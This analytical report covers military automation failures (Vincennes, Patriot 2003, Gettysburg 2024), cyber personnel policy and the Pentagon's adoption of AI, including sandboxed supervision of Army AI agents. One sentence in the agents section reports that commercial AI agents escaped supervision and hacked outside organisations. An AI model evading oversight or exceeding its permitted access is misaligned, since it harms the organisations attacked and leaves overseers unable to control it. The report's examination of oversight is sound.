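The navy's investigation supports neither claim. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying" types of aircraft. Its operators could not tell from the radar how large a contact was. People entered both labels, "assumed enemy" and "F-14". Aegis data showed a Mode III code, a steady climb and a position inside an airline corridor. Those facts fitted an airliner but did not prove it was one, since Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III codes and followed airline routes.

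Crowe thought correct data would probably not have changed Rogers's decision to fire. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on what the computer recorded. Fogarty's view is more convincing on the altitude, because the investigation called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. General Crist also thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

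The officers advising Rogers never looked at the measurements that would have corrected them. They trusted their colleagues, one of whom had trusted a misleading indicator. This was not algorithm aversion, because Aegis had produced no judgment for the crew to reject. The investigators recommended changes to the equipment, such as making the IFF indicator follow the selected track and displaying altitude on the large screens. They also wanted crews to practise against drones that flew like airliners. These measures address the mistakes better than telling crews to trust the computer more.

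### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot's computer made its own errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The system's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at missiles aimed at their radars.

Early on 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot unit's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, although other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. CSET's study notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the mistaken label.

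After that, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units kept the computer in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But with the computer in automatic mode, a launcher could fire once it was ready, and one did. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which, according to Hawley, it had found while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile.

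An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair. The officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and with a fully manual system his order would have done only what he intended.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same month of fighting, and even a very low error rate is dangerous with so many friendly aircraft in the sky. Patriot units shot down two of them, about one for every 20,000 flights, but those shootdowns made up two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent. A crew that had never seen the computer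 make a mistake in training could easily have believed a false warning.

The board named three failings. First, the encrypted IFF system, meant to identify friendly aircraft, performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, Aegis and the air force's radar aircraft did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically and in a way that taught operators to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the displays, software and training. New training alone could not have fixed the IFF system or the communications links.

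### Operating a console and supervising a system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team investigated, and in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) he gave two main causes of the problem. The designers had automated every function they could and left the crews to monitor the system. The crews then trusted the automation too much, as their training and commanders encouraged them to.

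Hawley distinguishes operating a console from supervising a computer. An operator makes most of the decisions, even if a computer helps, and keeps up the necessary skills by using them. A supervisor lets the computer run the engagement and steps in when it goes wrong. Supervision is harder than it looks. The supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but must understand how the computer classifies tracks, recognise a situation its designers did not foresee, and already know what is in the sky when the alarm sounds. Memorising a sequence of actions prepares a person to operate a console but not to supervise.

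The army had mainly taught crews to follow set sequences of steps. Its own board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" over judgment, and Hawley found that units aimed to certify people quickly for the crew rota. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even when the rules require a person to approve each shot.

The army gave Patriot a Weapon Safe setting, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to approve each engagement. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 to the training and taught trainees to question the computer's labels. Hawley's team also ran a trial course for crews from one unit, in which they practised on progressively harder cases under expert instructors. He reports good results but gives no figures. The air defence branch bought more of the practice equipment but largely ignored the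 new teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

In 2017 he was still reporting that courses were too short and that crews moved on before they became proficient. When events in tests of new software did not follow the script, operators repeated the kinds of mistake made in 2003. His views deserve some caution, since he had a long-standing stake in the argument and in the training he proposed. But the army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the training, and the Pentagon's chief weapons tester later found that Patriot required more expertise than the army's training standard provided.

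Hawley doubts that better training can fully solve the problem. People are poor at watching for rare events, and simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme ones. He calls the current arrangement a "dangerous middle ground", in which people must still step in when the machines fail but are badly placed to do so. He does not want to abandon automation, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm crews who approve every shot. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the air force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That protected aircraft, but an incoming ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came during that phase of the war, so the restriction was not tested against one.

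### Navy and army practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that the navy organised Aegis around human decisions, while the army organised Patriot around machine decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Under navy doctrine, they were to expect equipment to fail, and a 1991 training manual warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system might not be working properly. By contrast, army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode.

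The contrast is real, but it does not show that human control is more cautious. Under the same navy manual, crews who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply were to assume that the contact was an enemy. On the *Vincennes*, a person had already labelled the aircraft an enemy when it left the coast. Patriot did let people choose its mode in 2003, and units improvised a further check with their launchers. That check failed on 2 April because the battalion officer did not know, or did not remember, that the computer was in automatic mode.

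The evidence on schools and crews is more uneven. The navy's Aegis Training Center briefed the *Vincennes* crew on using the ship's radar in the Gulf a few weeks before they arrived, and the investigators judged the crew well trained apart from the air-warfare post. But the crew had missed two exercises designed for the region because the ship was deployed suddenly. Hawley describes constant turnover in Patriot units, caused partly by two wars and partly by the army's ordinary system of postings. Research suggests that operators need several years to become even moderately skilled. The *Vincennes*'s air-warfare officer had that experience, but his long service with the same shipmates also made him slower to doubt them, so a stable crew needs some habit of checking its own members.

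Differences between the two services' jobs could explain their outcomes as much as differences in their habits. In 2003 Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles, which gave them a strong reason to use automatic firing, while the *Vincennes* faced a single aircraft for seven minutes. The cruiser's watch list had 17 air-warfare posts, but a Patriot control station usually has a crew of about three. A Patriot battery could also lose contact with its headquarters and have little other information. The CSET study compares the two services' rules and outcomes but cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of these conditions.

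Another explanation is that software developers had too little contact with the people using their systems. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, blames this for several military accidents. It discusses the *Vincennes*, the 2003 shootdowns and an earlier Patriot failure. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and its clock had drifted by about a third of a second. At a Scud's speed, that put the radar's search more than 600 metres off target. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they had not expected crews to run the computer for so long.

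Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways. But *Machine Failing* denies that Dhahran was normal in this sense, because people understood the fault and could have fixed it. The IFF problem in 2003 fits the paper's argument, since exercises had exposed it years earlier. The battalion officer's order fits Hawley's better, because each part worked as designed but the combination surprised the people using it. Closer contact between crews and developers might still have led to a warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready.

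### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The navy's emphasis on human judgment did not prevent another mistake. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, where American ships were fighting Yemen's Houthi movement. Both crew members ejected, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18, but that missile deactivated before impact, according to The Washington Times (2025).

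The aircraft were returning to the carrier. The cruiser's IFF system had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared as unknown contacts. The watch in the CIC had just changed, and the new operators did not know about the fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that the team took the jets for enemy anti-ship cruise missiles. Other information available to the crew should have identified them as friendly.

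The equipment had been unreliable for some time. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, and that the ship had spent only seven of 45 days operating with the carrier's group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The navy has since spent $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

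In its summary of the investigation, the U.S. Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the group, weak cohesion within it and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. That was a harsher judgment than Rogers had received for an error that killed 290 people, but Rogers had been in a gun battle, while the *Gettysburg* was firing at jets returning to a nearby carrier.

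Aegis had the correct altitude on the *Vincennes*, but the officers did not look at it. The crew of the *Gettysburg* were relying on an identification system without knowing that part of it had failed, and training in when to trust a display would have helped them only if somebody had told them about the fault. The simplest precaution was a proper handover between watches, along with enough practice with the carrier's aircraft for the crew to know when to expect them back.

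## Cyber operations: a new career field that competes with industry

Cyber operations include defending military networks and spying on or attacking an enemy's. Operators work largely with commercial hardware and software that suppliers revise constantly, so their courses go out of date much faster than a reactor course. Almost any large company can use someone with this training, whereas few civilian employers need someone who can run an Aegis console. This labour market makes cyber operations the closest precedent for AI, because the companies that hire cyber operators will also want officers from the US Army's new AI specialty, 49B. A Pentagon review in 2020 acknowledged that military pay for cyber work lagged behind civilian pay, according to GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022). The army's electricians had faced a similar gap before 1914.

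Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) describes how the command first borrowed people and equipment from the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence. One officer still heads both organisations. In September 2014 the army made cyber a separate branch, with its own officers, enlisted specialists and school. The Marine Corps created a comparable career field in 2018.

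The Pentagon began building the Cyber Mission Force in 2012. By 2018 it had 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Some teams defend military networks, and others attack on behalf of regional commanders, track foreign hackers who threaten the country, or provide analysis.

The services recruit cyber personnel, give them their first training, and pay and promote them. Cyber Command sets the standard for each job on a team and directs the work. The services manage people by career field, while Cyber Command assigns them by "work role", and the career fields do not match the work roles. Federal News Network's *Here is what a separate cyber force could look like* (2025) reports that recruits from different services arrive at the command with uneven knowledge and experience.

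### One operator's path

An Interactive On-Net Operator works directly inside someone else's network, a job Cyber Command considers critical. To qualify, an Air Force officer completes a basic cyber course of six to nine months, then a series of advanced courses lasting a year or more, and then certification. GAO estimates that the whole process takes about three years.

If the basic course takes nine months and the advanced courses a year, about fifteen months remain. Certification takes part of that time, and waiting probably takes much of the rest. Army officials described delays between a candidate's nomination and the first course, then long breaks between courses. Marine officials mentioned slow security clearances. The army tried to teach some job-specific material in its entry course, but rules about course content and instructors made it hard to ensure this saved time later.

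The Air Force requires three more years of service after training, enough for one posting. Task & Purpose's *Officers only* (2026) reports that operators take about ten years to become fully proficient, roughly as long as fighter pilots. An officer who leaves when the obligation ends, about six years in, will have done only three years of qualified work and will not yet be fully proficient.

In 2022 the Marine Corps was getting far less than that. It required no extra service in return for the training, so a marine who began as early as possible had about 13 months left on the original enlistment after finishing. Officials put the cost of the training at $220,000 to $500,000 a person. That is $17,000 to $38,000 for each month of qualified service over 13 months, compared with $6,000 to $14,000 over three years. The army had a general rule, which GAO calculated would keep an officer for 1.88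 years. But army regulations did not list the course, so career counsellors could not apply the rule, and some officers left soon after certification.

Both services have since set clear obligations, and GAO had closed all its recommendations by April 2025. A longer obligation keeps an operator in uniform longer but does not shorten the three years of preparation.

### Readiness and retention

In May 2018 U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018) announced that all 133 teams were ready. Each had shown in simulated conditions that it could do its job under stress. Members then moved on, and by November many teams no longer had enough trained people to meet the command's standard, according to the GAO audit quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon’s Cyber Mission Force Needs Better Training Plan* (2019).

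The same audit found that Cyber Command was handing basic training over to the services without deciding how to check it. The Army and the Air Force had set no dates for validating their courses against the command's standards. Between 2013 and 2018, cyber personnel made about 700 requests to skip courses because of their experience, and about 85 per cent of the applicants had at least one approved. But GAO found that Cyber Command had not listed the tasks each basic course should teach, which the services needed to judge whether experience was equivalent to a course.

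Staffing figures for a whole specialty could also hide shortages in particular roles. In 2021 the army had filled 98 per cent of the posts in its main enlisted cyber specialty. Soldiers from that specialty fill eight work roles at Cyber Command, and the command's officials told GAO that three of those roles, all of high value, were critically short of people. Only the navy tracked its people by work role at the time, though the army, Air Force and Marine Corps had begun to do so by April 2025. The Marine Corps had a shortage that was clear from its staffing figures, with 56 per cent of its posts for defensive operators filled.

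The services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021. In 2017 the army paid 100 cyber specialists $2.9 million, an average of $29,000 each. In 2021 it paid 72 specialists $3.5 million, an average of about $48,600. The average may have risen because operators became more expensive to keep, but the army was also directing larger bonuses at people with advanced skills.

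Army officials defended the bonus by saying that replacing a certified on-net operator costs about $400,000, while the bonus for keeping one is $92,000 spread over six years. On those figures, the bonus saves money if at least one recipient in four would otherwise have left. Nobody knew the actual share, because the services judged bonuses by whether they met their staffing targets. GAO had asked the Pentagon in 2017 to measure the bonuses' efficiency, but the Pentagon had not done so by 2022.

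### Warrant officers

Bonuses do not help an operator whose next promotion leads away from technical work. Warrant officers rank between enlisted troops and commissioned officers, and most spend their careers in one technical speciality. The Air Force stopped appointing them in 1959. In February 2024 it announced their return for cyber and information technology, and the first 30 graduated that December from a new school at Maxwell Air Force Base. They do technical work and advise commanders, and they can be promoted without holding command posts. This career path should spare them the cycle of forgetting and relearning that Zeigler described in 1921.

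The army's experience suggests that the new ranks will fill slowly. It already had cyber warrant officers, and theirs were its worst-staffed cyber fields in 2021, with 68 per cent of posts filled in one and 54 per cent in another. Officials told GAO that warrant officers were in demand across the army and that the pandemic had cancelled or delayed their candidate school. The second field also took only soldiers who had another speciality, held a top-secret clearance and would serve three more years. A technical career may persuade experienced operators to stay, but the forces must recruit for it from the same few people whom private employers want.

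### The dispute over a Cyber Force

Advocates of a separate Cyber Force think these repairs miss the cause. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, says the cause is that cyber is no service's first priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*. The promotion record supports Montgomery. Lawfare's *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force* (2026) quotes Representative Pat Fallon, who counted about 13 generals and admirals at Cyber Command, only one of whom, a one-star general, had a cyber background. Under Rosen's theory, ambitious lieutenants would take that as a warning, much like the fate of the Tank Corps officers after 1920.

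In June 2026 a commission run by FDD and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, published a blueprint for the new service, which would have about 20,000 active-duty troops, up to 5,000 in the National Guard and 6,000 civilians. All the troops would be commissioned or warrant officers, on the reasoning that anyone who completes the training has earned the rank. They could do hands-on cyber work for their whole careers, and promotion would depend on their contribution to the mission.

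The opponents include two former heads of Cyber Command, Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service* reports their testimony that a new service would take too long to build, risk a top-heavy bureaucracy and make it unclear who defends the other services' networks. Both had run the existing system, so they had some reason to defend it. The commission was hardly neutral either, because its task was to design a Cyber Force, not to decide whether the country needed one.

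Much of the argument over a separate cyber branch is about whether cyber work differs between land, sea and air. US Special Operations Command takes elite troops from every service because commandos who work from submarines need different skills from those who work on land. FDD (2025) rejects that model for cyber, arguing that no cyber function belongs specifically to one of the older domains. The Congressional Research Service summarises critics' reply that an infantry division or a fleet may need cyber support immediately, and that a separate branch could be slow to provide it.

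The commission's own plan partly supports the critics, because each service would still build and secure its own networks. GAO (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in almost 440 Pentagon organisations that conduct cyber operations. The proposed service would have only about half that number, so the other services would still need to retain their own cyber specialists.

The commission estimates that setting up the service would cost $10 billion to $11 billion and says the existing services already spend much of this. The Congressional Research Service also cites estimates of up to $20 billion a year to run it, more than two and a half times the $7.7 billion the Pentagon requested for all cyberspace operations in 2027.

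### CYBERCOM 2.0 and the Senate vote

The Pentagon chose a middle course, which it calls CYBERCOM 2.0. The services would still supply the people, but Cyber Command would have more control over their careers and training. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon has also been known since that September, announced the plan on 6 November. It gives Cyber Command one body to manage talent, another to provide advanced training centrally and a third to develop new tools with industry and universities. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber adviser, has argued that better talent management will matter whichever services supply the force. Montgomery thinks the plan doesn't address the real problem, because the services would still put cyber second.

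The plan soon caused a problem with pay. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a single scheme to replace the services' older payments on 1 October and reward troops for reaching higher levels of skill in five work roles. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some troops stood to lose $100 to $1,000 a month. Army operators at the basic and senior levels would have lost pay in nearly all five roles. In a memo dated the day the scheme began, the Pentagon let troops in those roles keep whichever payment was higher until 30 September 2027.

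The scheme rewards the mastery that Cyber Command lacks. The Pentagon says more than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force has earned higher qualifications since June. But junior operators are years away from mastery, and they can compare this month's pay with a civilian offer.

That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 to reject Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create a Cyber Force within the Department of the Army. Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026) reports that ten Republicans and four Democrats voted against it, and nine Democrats and four Republicans voted for it. Opponents mainly argued that Congress should first read a study it had already ordered from the National Academies, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the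 cyber subcommittee, also doubted the timing because AI was changing how cyber security works.

As of late 2026, the Cyber Force therefore remains a proposal, and CYBERCOM 2.0 is the current policy. The narrow vote will probably not end the debate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?* points out that Congress dropped a plan for a space service in 2017 and created the Space Force two years later.

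### AI agents as basic operators

The AI issue Rounds raised is already affecting the work. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command, which supplies the army's share of the cyber teams, set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The task force began with about a dozen people under a colonel. By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

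At an army conference on 12 October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, described how the agents are supervised. The task force trains them and tests them in a sandbox, a sealed-off test network, before letting them onto the army's real one. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. The command treats the agents as newly qualified operators, "so they are basic", and loosens their limits step by step. Eubank said that so far none had strayed. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, adds that headquarters reviews daily and weekly which tasks agents may do alone, and that for now a human remains involved in all of them.

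This arrangement is more careful than Patriot's mostly all-or-nothing automatic firing in 2003, but it has two weaknesses. First, rules written after human mistakes may miss the ways an agent goes wrong. Eubank said the limits come from what people have learned over years of running, defending and attacking networks, and agents from leading AI companies have recently escaped supervision and hacked outside organisations. Second, the pressure to loosen the limits will be strong. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents that show the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

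The arrangement also needs people who know the work well enough to notice when an agent has done it badly, and in 2021 some of Cyber Command's most valuable roles were critically short of such people. Human experts start as basic operators, so if agents take over the basic jobs, the army will have to find another way to give its beginners ten years of practice.

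## Artificial intelligence: who is being trained, and for what

Army Cyber Command tests its AI agents on a sealed network and has experienced operators check their work. Most American troops began using AI with much less preparation. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its whole workforce access to a version of Gemini, Google's commercial language model. It later added Grok and ChatGPT (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By February 2026 more than a million people were using the site (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). The first users gave it mixed reviews and had many questions about how to use it in their daily work. The services are now trying to develop a group of specialists and broad AI literacy in a workforce that already has the tools.

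### The 49B officers

The US Army created its AI officer specialty, 49B, on 31 October 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025), officers with a few years' service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026 through the army's voluntary transfer programme. The army planned to move the selected officers into the specialty by 1 October 2026 and expected them to complete the change by 2027.

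The new officers take graduate-level courses and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The army wants them to help commanders decide faster, improve supply and maintenance, and bring robots into units. Army Times' *Army stands up AI, machine learning career field for officers* (2025) also lists "sharpen targeting". A 49B officer might therefore spend one posting predicting when trucks will break down and the next working on software that proposes what to attack, where an error would do far more harm.

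The army did not say how many officers it wanted, and it does not appear to have published how many it chose, so outsiders cannot tell whether the field attracted strong candidates or struggled to fill its places. The first group probably consists largely of people who already knew much of the subject. The army favoured applicants with advanced technical education and expected its first AI officers to be ready in less than two years, while Cyber Command needs about three to prepare an on-net operator. Starting with such people is sensible, but the army will run out of them and must then train officers from a lower starting point. It will also have to retain its AI officers, which has proved hard with cyber operators.

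The specialty's place in the army's structure matters as much as its courses. The number 49 already belonged to the army's operations research analysts, who work in a "functional area", a specialty outside the combat and support branches. Officers in such fields advise commanders and rarely command units. The navy made a similar arrangement in 1916 with officers who accepted engineering duty only. If Rosen is right about promotion, the field's prospects depend on whether some of its members become generals, which nobody will know for about twenty years. Unlike the army's Pentomic divisions, though, a new specialty would be easy to reverse.

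The army is also considering warrant officers for the specialty, and they would suit this work for the same reasons they suit cyber. It did not mention enlisted soldiers in its announcement, although it had earlier created a separate robotics technician job, which gives brigades and special forces groups an expert who also teaches about AI.

Other services are starting on a small scale. In December 2025 the Marine Corps chose seven people for AI fellowships, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2025). Two joined a programme that the Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other five went to the Naval Postgraduate School.

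The army has also borrowed expertise from industry. In June 2025 it commissioned technology executives from companies including Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in the reserve. A second group of three included the chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet services company, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*. In 1898 Captain Griffin of General Electric also brought industry's knowledge into military service, but his volunteers did electrical work, while the new officers advise senior leaders part-time. Some of them also work for companies that sell to the armed forces, so the army needs other people who can judge their advice.

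### Forty-five minutes for every marine

In May 2026 the Marine Corps ordered all active-duty troops and reservists to take a Basic AI Course by the end of the year. Marines take the course once, online, in about 45 minutes. According to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026), it covers the main concepts, ways AI can support decisions, and the use of commercial language models, and it aims to build awareness rather than technical skill. Intermediate and advanced courses are due to follow.

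A 45-minute course for roughly 200,000 marines takes 150,000 hours in total, or about 75 working years. The Corps could have used that time to put 37 officers through two-year master's degrees. The short course is still a reasonable choice, since 37 graduates could not watch over every marine with a chatbot. But 45 minutes is little time to learn how a tool goes wrong. The American army's six hours of gas training often proved too little in 1918, although many soldiers had at least worn a mask in a room full of tear gas. An equivalent exercise for AI would give marines a plausible but false answer and have them find the mistake.

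The Pentagon is still working out what all its personnel should know about AI. The Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board is drafting requirements that a senior training official called "very basic" (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). The department has gone further with its cyber security staff, making AI a "fundamental requirement" of their training (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

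Military colleges are adding AI too. In October 2026 the Naval Academy announced a new school for AI, information warfare and robotics, according to Soldier Systems (2026). The academy will have to make room for these subjects in its curriculum, as it had to for engineering after 1899.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Air Force, proposed a more flexible scheme in August 2026. According to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), RAND argued that the Air Force should treat AI as a matter of readiness in all its critical career fields, not just the technical ones. Officers and warrant officers would take short courses when they needed them and earn "stackable" certificates, small qualifications that build up over a career. The design suits a technology that changes quickly, because the Air Force could replace one module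 without rewriting a year-long course. Its weakness is that officers might hardly use the skills between courses and forget them, as Zeigler's imaginary ship designer forgot his subject at sea.

The army's tank and artillery units rely on master gunners, experienced soldiers who train crews and advise commanders on gunnery. Its doctrine writers have borrowed the name for the army's AI experts. The idea is attractive because a colleague who knows the work can correct a bad habit on the day it appears, which an online course cannot do.

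### A pyramid of skills

Cruickshank (2023), a researcher at West Point, criticised the common wish for "AI experts in uniform" in *An AI-Ready Military Workforce*, published in the National Defense University's journal. The paper proposed dividing the work among five layers of people, with far fewer in each higher layer.

Each higher level of skill should have fewer people, because it costs much more to teach than the one below and because most people who encounter AI will only use it. Fewer will need to maintain it, and very few will need to design it. Cruickshank gives no figures, but if each level were a tenth the size of the one below, a force of 10,000 users would have 1,000 trained leaders and buyers, 100 technicians, ten people able to build a custom solution for a unit, and one full expert.

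Cruickshank compares this with army medicine. Every soldier learns first aid, medics treat casualties in the field, an aid station stabilises them, and surgeons operate on the few who need it. If an army trained only surgeons, many casualties would die before reaching one.

| Layer | Work | American steps by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Operate AI-enabled equipment and notice when it fails | 45-minute course for marines; Pentagon baseline in preparation |
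| Leaders and buyers | Recognise problems AI could solve; judge what contractors offer | New Naval Academy school; RAND's certificate proposal |
| Technicians | Adjust models and check them against new data | Army cloud technician course; possible warrant officer track |
| Functionaries | Run complex systems and build quick solutions for units | 49B officers; Marine Corps fellows |
| Experts | Practise AI full-time | Executives advising the army part-time |

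Cruickshank wanted the military to train leaders and buyers first, then users and technicians as equipment arrived, and to give technicians priority over experts. The services have not followed that order. Users received GenAI.mil before most of them had any training, and the army's best-known step was to create specialists near the top of the pyramid. There still seem to be few technicians. The army had a technician course before Cruickshank wrote, but a career for technicians remains only a possibility.

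Cruickshank also argued that the military should avoid training many experts because they would rarely have expert work to do and would lose their skills. Cruickshank thought experts should serve in the reserves instead, since their civilian jobs would keep them in practice. The army's executives are in the reserve, but they fit this suggestion only partly because chief technology officers mostly manage other people's technical work.

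Changes in AI have weakened one part of the plan. Cruickshank expected each model to be narrow, built into a particular vehicle or sensor, and maintained partly by soldiers. That still describes an image-recognition program on a drone, but GenAI.mil gives everyone the same few general-purpose models, which their makers maintain. Soldiers have less need to adjust these models and more need to judge them from outside, so buyers and testers matter more than the pyramid suggests. Training users is also harder, because a chatbot that drafts a supply request well may still invent a paragraph of regulations.

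The Pentagon cannot say how many people it has in each layer, because it has never fully defined its AI workforce. GAO recommended that it set a timetable for defining it and put someone in charge. Those recommendations were still open in May 2026.

### Fewer testers

The weapons that need testing are arriving quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon named seven lead projects in a new strategy for speeding up AI, its third in four years by the count of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). One project, Swarm Forge, takes new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, according to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. Another, Agent Network, is due to give American forces in the Pacific their first targeting agents within a year.

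The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads an independent office that assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled before the cut. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts.

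The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). But the number of programmes for each authorised post rose from about two to nearly four. The office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme for buying new equipment, although Congress had given it money specifically to do more in that scheme.

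Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office performed redundant tasks the law did not require, and that removing them would save $300 million a year. He later described the wider policy as a decision to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some merit, because a weapon that arrives two years late protects nobody in the meantime, and a vendor may update its software several times before a traditional test is complete. Some programmes also left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

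The cuts were nevertheless bad for AI testing. The office closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies, although its cyber team recovered from five posts to nine. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more weapons, often outside their own background. Frequent updates to AI models are also a reason to test more often, since a new version may fail where the old one worked. GAO warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. It identified no such case, but this is weak reassurance because a shortage of testers makes faults harder to find.

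### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's AI office has the main responsibility for AI across the department, including its policy on safe and lawful use. When the Pentagon announced the office in December 2021, it meant the office to be "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it down a level, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The office describes the move as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, and closer ties to researchers may do that. But it no longer has a direct route to the deputy secretary, the only official besides the secretary who could overrule a reluctant military service.

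On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, and in November the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the order kept the existing legal definition, so the term covers the same systems as before, and that the office's programmes continue unchanged. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The name also makes instructors' work slightly harder, because they must teach marines to doubt a product whose official name suggests that its judgement is better than theirs.

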